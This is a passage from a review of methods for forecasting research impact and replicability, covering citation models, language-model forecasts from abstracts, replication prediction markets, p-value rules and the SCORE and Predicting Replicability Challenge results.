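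### Adding readers and journals

Other information improves predictions most when there are few early citations to use. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations*, studied 293,538 publications from 2010 to 2012 with at least one author in Italy. They predicted citations after 11 years, relative to the field and year, from early citations and other facts, including how many people had saved the paper in Mendeley, a program for organizing references. The table shows the typical error on a logarithmic scale.

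| Years since publication | Citations and field | With journal impact factor | With readership and all other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.427 | 0.396 | 0.363 |
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.305 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.193 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.117 |

Adding other factors, including the number of authors and references, funding, open access and international collaboration, reduced the forecast error by 15% in the year of publication, by 4% after two years and by less than 2% after six. Waiting one more year for citations improved the forecast far more than adding all these factors did.

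The study reports that citations and field alone explain 67% of the variance in the first year and 89% after two years. These figures look inflated, because impact in the publication year had a correlation of only 0.39 with impact after 11 years (15% of the variance), and impact after two years had a correlation of 0.72 (52%). The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the regressions had no constant term. Without one, statistical software usually measures variation from zero instead of from the average, which makes any forecast look better. The errors in the table are not affected.

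### Papers recognized late

Some papers attract little notice for decades and then suddenly become influential. Bibliometricians call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted to measure how common they are without choosing an arbitrary minimum length of sleep. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year, and add up how far the paper falls below the line on the way:

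B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t).

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t alone, ℓ_t is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 10 in its peak year has B = 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If its annual citations had instead climbed steadily from 0 to 10, B would be zero. Dividing by c_t gives less weight to a shortfall in years when the paper received more citations.

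Ke and colleagues calculated B for about 22 million papers across the sciences and social sciences, and separately for 384,649 physics papers. They found a continuous range of values, with no natural boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, and in that sense they are right to conclude that late recognition is not exceptional. But high values of B are still rare. In physics, the fitted curve implies that papers become roughly 20 times rarer with each tenfold increase in B.

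The extreme cases include the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics, and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson that was rarely cited for more than a century. Many sleeping beauties became highly influential more than 50 years after publication, often in a different discipline. Nobody could have predicted this from citation counts after five years, and reviewers probably couldn't have predicted it either, since the field that eventually used the result may not have existed yet.

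Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that their formula can't predict late surges in citations. Citations to old papers on superconductivity jumped after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. Citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random graphs rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged.

Highly novel papers have a milder version of the same problem. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) identified them by whether they cited combinations of journals that earlier papers had not cited together. These papers gathered citations slowly at first but were more likely to be among the most cited in the long run. Grant reviewers also tend to mark down the most novel proposals, so a funder that used early citations to correct its panels' judgments could undervalue novel work again.

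### Merit or a head start

Early citations may predict later ones because both reflect a good paper, or because an early lead brings more readers and therefore more citations. The formula includes both effects, so one can calculate citation totals without the second. If new citations depended only on appeal and ageing, the total would be mλΦ. The papers with λ = 1.5 and λ = 2 would then end with 45 and 60 citations, a lead of one third for the latter. With the effect of accumulated attention included, they end with 104 and 192, a lead of 84%.

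Wang, Song and Barabási found that a version of their model without accumulated attention worked for papers with few citations but failed for those with more. This is evidence that papers gain citations in proportion to those they already have, though other causes could produce the same curve, such as a good idea spreading through a growing field.

We can't tell from the fitted λ how much of a paper's impact is due to merit. λ measures how the research community responded to a paper, and a paper that got lucky early on will have a higher λ. The same problem affects apparent evidence for merit. Wang, Song and Barabási selected papers with λ close to 1 from *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*. Papers in *Cell* started ahead and those in *Physical Review B* started behind, but after 20 years their citation counts had largely converged. This convergence doesn't show that a journal's prestige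 gives only a temporary advantage, because Wang and colleagues apparently estimated λ from the same citation histories, and papers with the same λ have the same final total by definition. Any lasting benefit from appearing in *Cell* would have raised λ.

Experiments are more informative. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that showing readers a low citation count lowers their opinion of a paper, so citation counts have at least some causal effect. Their cumulative effect over decades is unknown. Some papers, known as sleeping beauties, become highly cited after a slow start. When Ke and colleagues simulated citations that depended only on earlier citations, the simulation produced no delays as extreme as the real ones.

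If early citations attract more citations, a lucky start predicts later citations as well as merit does, so the reason a paper was cited early doesn't matter for forecasting alone. It does matter when a funder uses the forecast to decide whom to support, because giving money to researchers whose papers had a lucky start won't make their next paper any better.

### Forecasts from an author's record

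Before a paper exists, the most obvious evidence of its future impact is its authors' earlier work. In 2012, Acuna and colleagues published a formula for predicting a scientist's h-index years ahead, according to Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed*. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Physics Today's *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* reports that the formula combined five measures of a scientist's record.

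The h-index is easy to predict because it can never fall. A scientist with an h-index of 20 today will have at least 20 in five years, even if they publish nothing more. Their old papers can also keep raising it as they collect more citations. An accurate forecast of a scientist's h-index is therefore weak evidence that anyone can predict the impact of their future work.

Penner and colleagues (2013) tested such forecasts on the records of several groups of scientists. Olena reports in *Impact Forecasts Cloudy* that these included 476 physicists and that the forecasts predicted future impact poorly. Part of the apparent accuracy came from mixing scientists of different ages, since senior scientists have a higher h-index both now and later. Among people at the same career stage, the forecasts were much less accurate, especially for those just starting out. Committees would most want such help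 when hiring and awarding early-career grants.

Sinatra and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most-cited paper was about equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers they published. They modelled a paper's citations as the product of a stable factor belonging to the scientist and a random factor belonging to the paper. If that is right, a long publication record helps predict how well a scientist's papers will do on average, but not which one will be cited most.

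### Forecasts from the text

Researchers can try to distinguish between works by the same author using models that take a paper's title and abstract as input. The table gives the Spearman correlations between predicted and actual rankings for two sets of forecasts from 2026.

| Forecast | Papers | Citations counted over | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAI, from text and date | All fields on arXiv, early 2021 | 5 years | 0.62 |
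| MIRAI, from text and date | All fields on arXiv, early 2024 | 2 years | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, from text | Same as above | 2 years | 0.34 |
| PreScience, from text | AI, 2024–2025 | 1 year | 0.46 |
| PreScience, from author and reference records | Same as above | 1 year | 0.37 |
| PreScience, best method | Same as above | 1 year | 0.53 |

In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) built a dataset of nearly 3 million papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or alongside publication. A language model turns each title and abstract into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small neural network learns to predict citations from these numbers and the date. If predictions and logarithms of citations are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.62 between them means the model correctly picks the more cited of two random papers about 72% of the time.

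For the 2024 papers, Li and Jacobson also had two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Hermes 3, estimate citations without any special training. They chose these models because both have knowledge cutoffs in late 2023, so their training data should contain nothing about how the papers fared. The top 5% of papers in MIRAI's ranking received 36.7% of all citations, compared with 23.4% for the top 5% in GPT-4o's ranking and 18.8% in Hermes 3's. A random 5% would receive about 5% on average. Newer language models might well do better, but many were trained on data that includes what happened to these papers.

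Li and Jacobson took care to keep future outcomes out of the training data. To forecast from the start of 2021, they used five-year citation counts only for papers old enough to have them by then, and shorter counts for newer ones. But the language model that encodes the text is more recent than the 2021 papers, so its own training data may have included information about which topics later became popular.

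Much of MIRAI's success may also come from telling fields apart. Li and Jacobson deliberately did not adjust citations for field, so a model could predict them with some accuracy just by distinguishing machine learning papers from pure mathematics papers, which get fewer citations. They cite an earlier text-based model by Hirako and colleagues that reached 0.44 within computational linguistics alone.

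A test of research ideas also suggests that MIRAI has learned what attracts attention more than what makes research good. Li and Jacobson had a language model write 32 proposals at a time and kept the one that MIRAI ranked highest. Another language model rated the selected proposals 0.8 points higher for significance on a 10-point scale than unselected ones, but found no clear difference in novelty or technical soundness.

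*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts within AI, which removes the broadest differences between fields. The training papers dated from October 2023 to September 2024, and the 52,836 test papers came from the following year. A paper's text alone predicted its citations better than numerical measures of its authors' records and of the citations to the papers it built on. Adding the text of the authors' earlier papers and of the main references raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.50, and then adding the numerical measures raised it only to 0.51. The best result, 0.53, came from an AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own methods.

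The average error of that best method was 4.3 citations. That error is hard to interpret, because the average paper had only 5.8 citations, and predicting the same low number for every paper might have done almost as well.

Ajith and colleagues fixed every author's record and every reference's citation count at the date of publication, which kept later success out of those inputs. But their training targets seem to include later information. The 12-month citation count of a paper from September 2024 was not complete until September 2025, when most of the test papers had already appeared, so a forecaster in October 2024 could not have learned from it. MIRAI's training procedure avoids this problem.

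Text-based models' predictions correlate with citations at around 0.5, compared with a rough estimate of 0.3 for reviewers' scores across all submissions to a machine-learning conference. This suggests that much of what determines citations is visible in the abstract, including the topic, which reviewers seldom discuss. It doesn't show that the models are better judges, because the two figures cover different papers and the reviewers weren't trying to predict citations.

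In *SCIIMPACT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed language models two papers from the same field and year, one with at least twice as many citations as the other, and asked which had more impact. Random guessing would be right half the time. The best model without special training, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 68.8% of the time on citations. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 63.0% to 69.9% after training on similar pairs.

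These results are weaker evidence of foresight than MIRAI's, because the papers date from 2001 to 2020 and the models are far more recent. A model may have been trained on text describing one of the papers as famous. Zhu and colleagues argue that memorization can't be the main factor, since training on the task would then have helped little. But that training could also improve how a model uses memorized information. To check for leaked clues, they removed signs of popularity from the descriptions of software, datasets and AI models. This barely changed the results, but they did not run the check on the citation pairs.

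The models did best at distinguishing papers that had led to a Nobel Prize from other papers by the same scientist, and after training they were right about 90% of the time. Prize-winning papers are also the most likely to be discussed in a language model's training data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't purely measure forecasting, and that a cleaner test would control for information the models could already have.

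## Prediction markets on replication studies

In a replication market, researchers bet on whether a published finding will recur when another team repeats the study. These markets forecast validity, not impact, but their forecasts are easy to score. Across 103 findings from four projects, the market forecasts were right 73% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting failure. However, a simple rule based on the original paper's statistics did almost as well, and researchers did much worse when they bet on new hypotheses. Success at predicting replication is also weak evidence that researchers can predict impact, because replicable findings don't seem to be cited more in most of the fields studied.

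### From the claim to the payout

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the data from four projects with similar designs. The organizers picked one key finding from each paper and planned a replication that followed the original method closely, usually with more participants. Each finding had its own contract, which paid one token if the replication succeeded and nothing if it failed. In three of the projects, success meant an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.) Traders could read the original paper and the replication plan. They also knew the replication's statistical power, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size.

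The organizers gave traders $50 or $100 to trade with and paid them based on how their bets turned out, so traders didn't risk their own money (Viganola, Buckles and colleagues, 2021, *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*). The markets stayed open for 10 days to two weeks.

With only a few dozen traders, someone who wanted to buy might have found nobody willing to sell. A computer program therefore took the other side of every trade and set the price by a formula. Viganola and colleagues give the details for their own market, where a contract paid 100 points and the price was

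p = 100 × exp(s/b) / (exp(s/b) + 1).

Here s is the net number of contracts the program has sold so far. The constant b, set to 50, controls how slowly the price moves. Before anyone trades, s is 0 and the price is 50 points, which corresponds to a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 69% and buys 40 contracts. Since s/b is now 0.8, the price rises to 69. The first contract costs about 50 points and the last about 69, and adding up the prices along the way gives a total cost of

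100 × 50 × ln[(exp(0.8) + 1) / 2] = 2,390 points.

The contracts pay 4,000 points if the claim holds up, for a profit of 1,610, and nothing if it doesn't, in which case the trader loses the 2,390 points spent. At a 69% chance of success, the expected profit is 370 points. Buying more would not increase it, because the next contract would cost 69 points and be worth 69 on average. In that market 10,000 points were worth $25, so the trader risked about $6 to win about $4.

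Another trader who disagrees can bet against the claim and push the price back down. The final price depends partly on how much money each side is willing to spend, so it is only an approximate probability.

Replication outcomes are also noisy. In the first two projects, the replications had about 90% power to detect an effect as large as the original one. But published effects tend to be exaggerated. If the true effect is half as large as the original estimate, the chance of a significant result falls to about 37%, so most replications will fail even though the effect is real. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) argues that significant findings can replicate poorly even if nobody has manipulated the analysis or hidden null results. A trader who correctly judges that an effect is real can therefore still lose the bet.

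### The record on 103 findings

The table shows how the markets did in each project. A price of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success. The last column gives the rank correlation between prices and outcomes.

| Project | Replicated | Average price | Market right | Survey right | Always naming the commoner outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 15 of 40 (38%) | 56% | 70% | 58% | 63% | 0.42 |
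| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 11 of 18 (61%) | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 0.30 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% | 0.76 |
| Social Science Replication Project | 13 of 21 (62%) | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% | 0.84 |
| All | 50 of 103 (49%) | 63% | 73% | 66% | 51% | 0.57 |

(The paper's own table gives 51 successes and 76 correct market predictions in total, but the projects add up to 50 and 75.)

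Market prices had an ordinary correlation of 0.581 with replication outcomes, compared with 0.564 for the average answers in a survey that the same people completed before trading. Both are much higher than most correlations between reviewers' scores and citations, though replication and citations are too different for a direct comparison.

Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer, in *Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys*, report Brier scores of 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the survey. Always forecasting the overall replication rate of 49% would have scored 0.25, and forecasting each project's own rate would have scored 0.24. The markets therefore had a little under a quarter less error than a forecaster who knew only the overall rate.

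The markets' accuracy varied widely between projects. In economics, the market did no better than predicting that every study would replicate. In the social science project, which covered experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, the market was right about 18 of 21 studies. One possible reason is that the replications in the last two rows had much more statistical power. The social science project kept collecting data until it had 90% power to detect an effect half as large as the original, and Many Labs 2 pooled data from many laboratories. Chance affects the results of high-powered replications less, so equally well-informed forecasts should correlate more strongly with them. Four projects are too few to confirm this explanation, and the forecasters and fields also differed.

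Predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, while only 47 of the 72 priced higher succeeded. Grant reviewers likewise seem better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. But traders' optimism probably explains part of the difference. Average prices were 14 percentage points above the actual success rate, so a finding had to look very doubtful before its price fell below 50%. Gordon and colleagues add that some of the findings that failed to replicate in the first two projects may be real effects that the replications missed.

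The optimism also made the markets less accurate. Subtracting the same 14 points from every price would have lowered their Brier score from 0.192 to about 0.172. A forecaster could not have known the exact correction in advance, but could have estimated it roughly from the earlier projects.

### What a market adds to a survey

Surveys are cheaper than markets and rank findings almost as well. In the pooled data, market prices and average survey answers had a correlation of 0.85. Markets made 75 correct predictions and surveys made 68, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

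Gordon and colleagues found a clear advantage for the markets in absolute error, the gap between forecast and outcome (0.384 for markets against 0.423 for surveys), but that measure rewards exaggerated forecasts. Someone who believes a finding has a 70% chance of replicating has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if they forecast 70%, but only 0.30 if they forecast 100%. Averaging survey answers pulls forecasts towards the middle, while trading pushes prices further apart, so the markets would have some advantage on this measure even if traders knew no more than survey respondents. The Brier score doesn't reward exaggeration, and on that score the markets' lead was only 0.013.

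Other ways of combining survey answers close most of the gap. Using the share of respondents who thought a finding would replicate, instead of their average probability, reduced the absolute error to 0.39. Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer also tried using only the quarter of respondents whose answers varied most from one finding to the next. The average of those respondents' answers was right 76% of the time with a Brier score of 0.181, better than the market. People who give nearly every finding the same probability may have little idea which ones will fail. Respondents can be selected this way without knowing the outcomes, but the one-quarter cutoff may have been chosen because it worked, so it needs a test on new data.

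Traders also seem to have most of the useful information before trading starts. About 65% of the reduction in error came in the first hour of trading, and after the first week prices mostly fluctuated without getting more accurate.

The markets may still have helped by improving the survey answers. In all these projects people took the survey first, and they may have answered more carefully because they were about to bet on the same questions. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) suggests randomizing the order to test this.

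### Twenty-eight classic findings

Chandrashekar and colleagues ran markets on replications of well-known results in social psychology and decision making. Students and early-career researchers, organized from the University of Hong Kong, were conducting the replications. The original papers had a median of 1,039 citations. Each trader received $50, and 64 people traded in the first round in 2019 and 50 in the second in 2020. Unused points were worth nothing, so even traders without a strong opinion had a reason to bet.

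Sixteen of the 28 findings (57%) replicated. The average market price was 70% and the average survey forecast was 65%. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for the market (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 for the survey (-0.12 to 0.58). Each method predicted 18 outcomes correctly, only two more than predicting success every time would have. The Brier scores were 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey. Forecasting the 57% base rate for every finding would have scored 0.245.

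These results look worse than the earlier ones, but 28 findings are too few to show that markets have become less accurate, since the market's interval includes the pooled figure of 0.58. The market correlation was 0.08 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, and with such small samples even that difference could be due to chance. The task was also harder in one respect, because success for eight of the findings depended on how many of several tests came out significant. Chandrashekar and colleagues had no preregistered analysis plan and describe their results as exploratory.

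In a slightly earlier project, the forecasts determined which replications took place. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, invited 162 social scientists to trade on 41 online experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They announced beforehand that they would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the rest. A contract can only pay out if the experiment is replicated, so without the random choices traders would have ignored any experiment likely to end up in the middle.

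Ten of the 12 highest-priced findings (83%) replicated, against four of the 12 lowest-priced ones (33%). The average prices in the two groups were 87% and 30%, so the traders were well calibrated. The correlation with outcomes was 0.505 for market prices and 0.476 for the survey. These correlations probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because choosing cases from both ends of the scale strengthens a correlation. The Brier score was 0.188 for the market and 0.202 for the survey. As in Chandrashekar and colleagues' study, there was some evidence that the market had a smaller absolute error than the survey, but none that it had a better Brier score.

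Across the 157 findings in the three sets, the average Brier score was about 0.196 for markets and 0.211 for surveys, compared with 0.25 for the base rate. Correcting for optimism does not always improve the scores. Subtracting 14 points from every price would have improved the score for the 28 classic findings from 0.22 to about 0.20, but slightly worsened the score for the online experiments, because traders there overestimated the success rate by only 5 points.

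### A rule based on the p-value

The original papers may have contained much of what the forecasters knew. If a study just reached significance, with a p-value of 0.04, luck probably helped, and a replication will often not reach significance. An effect with a p-value of 0.0001 can shrink more and still be significant. In the pooled data, about 74% of findings with original p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with higher p-values.

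*Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a blog post on the pooled analysis, turns this into a rule that predicts success if the p-value is below 0.005 and failure otherwise. The rule was right for 74 of the 103 findings, and the markets were right for 75. Its predictions of failure were correct 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the markets, and its predictions of success were correct 71% of the time, compared with 65%. The post concludes that such rules perform nearly as well as markets and are far easier to apply to thousands of papers. Chandrashekar et al. and Holzmeister et al. both accept that the p-value is a practical alternative because it requires no new data.

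The objection is strong if the aim is to sort findings into likely successes and likely failures, but weaker if the aim is to estimate probabilities. Using the success rate on each side of the cutoff as the forecast (71% and 28%, by the post's count) would have produced a Brier score of about 0.202, where lower is better. This is close to the markets' 0.192, but the two rates were calculated from the outcomes themselves. Removing the markets' average optimism, which also requires knowing the outcomes, lowers their score to 0.172.

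Traders also had information that the p-value doesn't contain. In the post's regression on both predictors, each contributed independently. Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer found the same using the AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity, so lower values are better. The AIC was 131 for a model based on p-values, 114 for one based on prices and 105 for one that used both. Traders could see the p-values, so the improvement from adding them to the price model suggests that traders gave them too little weight.

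The rule was also less consistent across fields. It did better than the markets in social psychology, but among the 49 other findings it was right 61% of the time, while the markets were right 69% of the time. Predicting success every time would have been right 65% of the time. With samples this small, these differences are only suggestive.

Neither method uses the rest of the literature as well as it could. The post's example is a 1991 study by Schwarz, Strack and Mai, which reported that people rate their life as a whole differently if they are first asked about their marriage. A 2005 meta-analysis had already found a much smaller effect. The replication failed, though the market had given it a 72% chance of success.

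### New hypotheses and cancer experiments

Funders usually have to judge research before it is done, when there is no p-value to look up. Viganola and colleagues tested prediction markets in that situation. They used experiments from a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which studied what motivates groups to innovate by having volunteers play an online game. Thirty-nine people, mostly academics, forecast the results for 22 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as supported if the data pointed in the predicted direction and were at least 10 times as likely under the hypothesis as under the alternative.

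Only six of the 22 hypotheses were supported, but the average price was 58%. The rank correlation with outcomes was 0.31 for prices and 0.14 for the survey, and neither was statistically significant. The individual forecasts that Viganola and colleagues published give a Brier score of about 0.27 for the market and 0.26 for the survey. Forecasting 50% for every hypothesis would have scored 0.25, and forecasting the true rate of 27% would have scored 0.20.

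This failure came mostly from optimism rather than an inability to rank the hypotheses. The prices had an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, which is respectable but could easily be luck with only six successes. If every price had been 31 points lower, the Brier score would have been about 0.18. The forecasters had little way of knowing that so few hypotheses would be supported, and funders have the same problem with unfamiliar kinds of projects.

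Viganola and colleagues think the missing p-values made the task harder, but they also mention the small sample and the unfamiliar criterion for success. New results are sometimes easier to predict. In an earlier project they cite, survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect sizes found in new experiments.

Cancer researchers did even worse at predicting whether published findings would replicate. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast the results of the first six mouse experiments that a large project was replicating. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a replication would be statistically significant and a 50% chance that it would find an effect as large as the original. None of the five replications with results at the time succeeded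 on either criterion. The experts' mean Brier score was 0.40 overall and 0.55 for the forecasts of significance alone, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Experts did somewhat worse on experiments close to their own research, with a Brier score of 0.61 for predicting significance compared with 0.52 on other experiments, though the difference was only marginally significant. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Novo Nordisk study, in which specialists predicted outcomes better. Every replication in this study failed, so the Brier score was the average of the squared forecasts, and the most pessimistic forecasters scored best. The result shows that specialists were more optimistic about work in their own area, but it can't show whether they were worse at telling which experiments would replicate.

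Five experiments are also a small part of the whole project, which eventually repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers, out of a planned 193 from 53 (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). Many of the original papers left out information needed to repeat the work. The forecasters may therefore have been optimistic partly about how easily another laboratory could copy the methods, rather than about whether the original findings were true.

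### Whether replicable findings are cited more

A forecaster can judge how strong the evidence for a finding is without knowing how much interest the finding will attract. But if sound findings were cited more, skill at predicting replication would still help in predicting citations.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared 80 papers from three of the four projects in the pooled analysis. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. Papers with lower market prices also had more citations, so the prices that helped predict replication would have been misleading as forecasts of impact. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they acknowledge that their data can't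 establish the cause.

The paper's press release misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the paper, points out the mistake and also objects to calling a paper "nonreplicable" just because one replication missed a p-value threshold.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's finding is fragile. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) reanalysed the data and found no relation between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. Raff argues that the original model was unsuitable because it assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean, whereas the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which partly address this problem. But the standard deviation was still about 710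 citations. If the 80 papers were split evenly between those that replicated and those that didn't, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 160 citations, roughly as large as the effect. Their regression compares papers within the same project, which removes some of that variation, but a few highly cited papers could still have a large influence on the result.

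The two analyses also cover different papers. Raff used 139 and could not work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy arrived at 80. The difference is probably that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy included only the 41 psychology papers that had both prediction markets and completed replications, while Raff included all 100 from that project. The negative relation may therefore hold only in the smaller sample.

Raff did find that reproducible work was cited more in medicine and machine learning. The machine-learning papers were ones Raff had tried to reproduce, many out of personal interest, so they may not be typical of the field.

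*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) provides evidence from a larger dataset that citation counts and replication success are unrelated in psychology. Of 190 replication attempts, 80 succeeded, and citation counts did not usefully predict which. The estimated relation was slightly positive, but the data were about 13 times as likely if there was no relation as if there was one. All these studies probably understate any connection between soundness and citations across science as a whole, because the replication projects mostly repeated findings from prominent journals, where work that nobody believed or noticed rarely appears.

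A replication can also change a paper's later impact, though apparently not by much. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citation trends after the failed replications were published, and only 12% of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) examined a larger sample of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by an average of 14% over the following 14 years.

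## Automated forecasts of replication

A replication market needs dozens of researchers and a week or more of trading, so it can cover only a small part of the literature. Software could score a paper in seconds, but its forecasts have been less reliable. In a large American programme that published its results in 2026, three automated systems could not distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't, while human forecasters did fairly well. In a later competition, every team did worse than a constant forecast of 50% in the first round, all did better in the second, and only about half did better in the third.

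### SCORE's human and machine forecasts

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) programme in 2019. The US military uses social science to plan and invest, and wanted automated tools that would give each claim a "confidence score", according to DARPA's programme summary, *SCORE*. Adam Russell, who came up with the programme, imagined a kind of credit score for science, The New York Times (2026) reports.

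The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated the replications, summarized the results in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). SCORE sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social-science journals between 2009 and 2018. Researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 of the papers, and 49% replicated by the usual criterion of a statistically significant result in the original direction.

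Two teams collected human forecasts for about 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates with a formula. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. Both had a median AUC of 0.76. The markets classified 73% of the findings correctly and the discussion groups 68%. The press release's figures of 76% and 78% come from the best of several ways of scoring each method.

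If about half of the 37 findings replicated, an AUC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.08. The forecasters were therefore very probably better than chance, but the sample is too small to show which method works better.

The automated systems did much worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three. One was a market of software traders, and the others used methods such as extracting a paper's features or analysing the structure of its argument. Their scores matched the overall distribution of human judgments modestly well but did not separate replicable claims from the rest.

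Rajtmajer and colleagues had few replication outcomes to train their systems on, so they designed the systems to predict experts' judgments instead. Even a system that predicted those judgments perfectly would have repeated all the experts' mistakes. SCORE's result is therefore stronger evidence against imitating forecasters than against training systems directly on replication outcomes.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

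The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public competition that opened in 2025, tested automated forecasts of replication. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. They received an initial training set of 300 replication outcomes, then gave each new claim a score from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating. Each team could enter up to three sets of scores per round, and the set with the lowest Brier score counted.

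For each claim, the Center for Open Science provided the text of the result, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim, with a p-value of 0.006, was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The first round used SCORE replications whose outcomes were still unpublished, so neither the teams nor their language models could look them up.

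| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries closed | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between top and bottom fifths of forecasts | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The 0.25 baseline is the Brier score for predicting 50% every time. Predicting the true replication rate every time would have scored at best 0.247 in any round, so the simpler baseline is fair. All the teams beat random scores in the first round, but that is easy, because random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have an expected Brier score of 0.33.

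Before the second round, the organizers released the first round's outcomes for training. All eight returning teams had lost to the baseline in the first round and beat it in the second, so better teams joining can't fully explain the improvement. A preprint on the two rounds, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. It also reports that the top models matched or beat earlier forecasts of the same claims, depending on the comparison. Using only the top models somewhat overstates how well the models performed, because nobody could have known in advance which of the many entries would be best.

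Better training data may explain the improvement, since the new examples probably resembled the second round's claims more closely than those from older replication projects did. But teams also had more time to develop their methods, and the published results of the first two rounds don't describe how the best entries worked.

Tyner, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2026), explains the changes by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

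Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), the score from always forecasting the base rate, p. Calibration error measures how far forecasts are from the actual replication rates of the claims given those forecasts. Resolution measures how much replication rates differ between claims with high forecasts and claims with low ones.

The Center for Open Science wants models that consistently score below 0.20 before anyone relies on them for evaluating research. The second-round models were some way from that. About 78% of the claims in their top fifth replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth and roughly 55% in between. Their resolution was therefore about

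0.2 × (0.78 − 0.55)² + 0.2 × (0.33 − 0.55)² = 0.02.

With an uncertainty of 0.247, a perfectly calibrated model with that resolution would score about 0.227. Differences among the middle claims might lower this to 0.22. To reach 0.20, a typical model would have to become much better at telling claims apart, not just less overconfident.

The third round used new replications of research on health behaviour. Tyner attributes the weaker results more to poor calibration than to slightly lower resolution, since the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than predicted. The lower replication rate may explain some of the poor calibration. A model whose average forecast was still 55% when only 46% of claims replicated would score about 0.008 (0.09²) worse, which could erase most of a small lead over the baseline.

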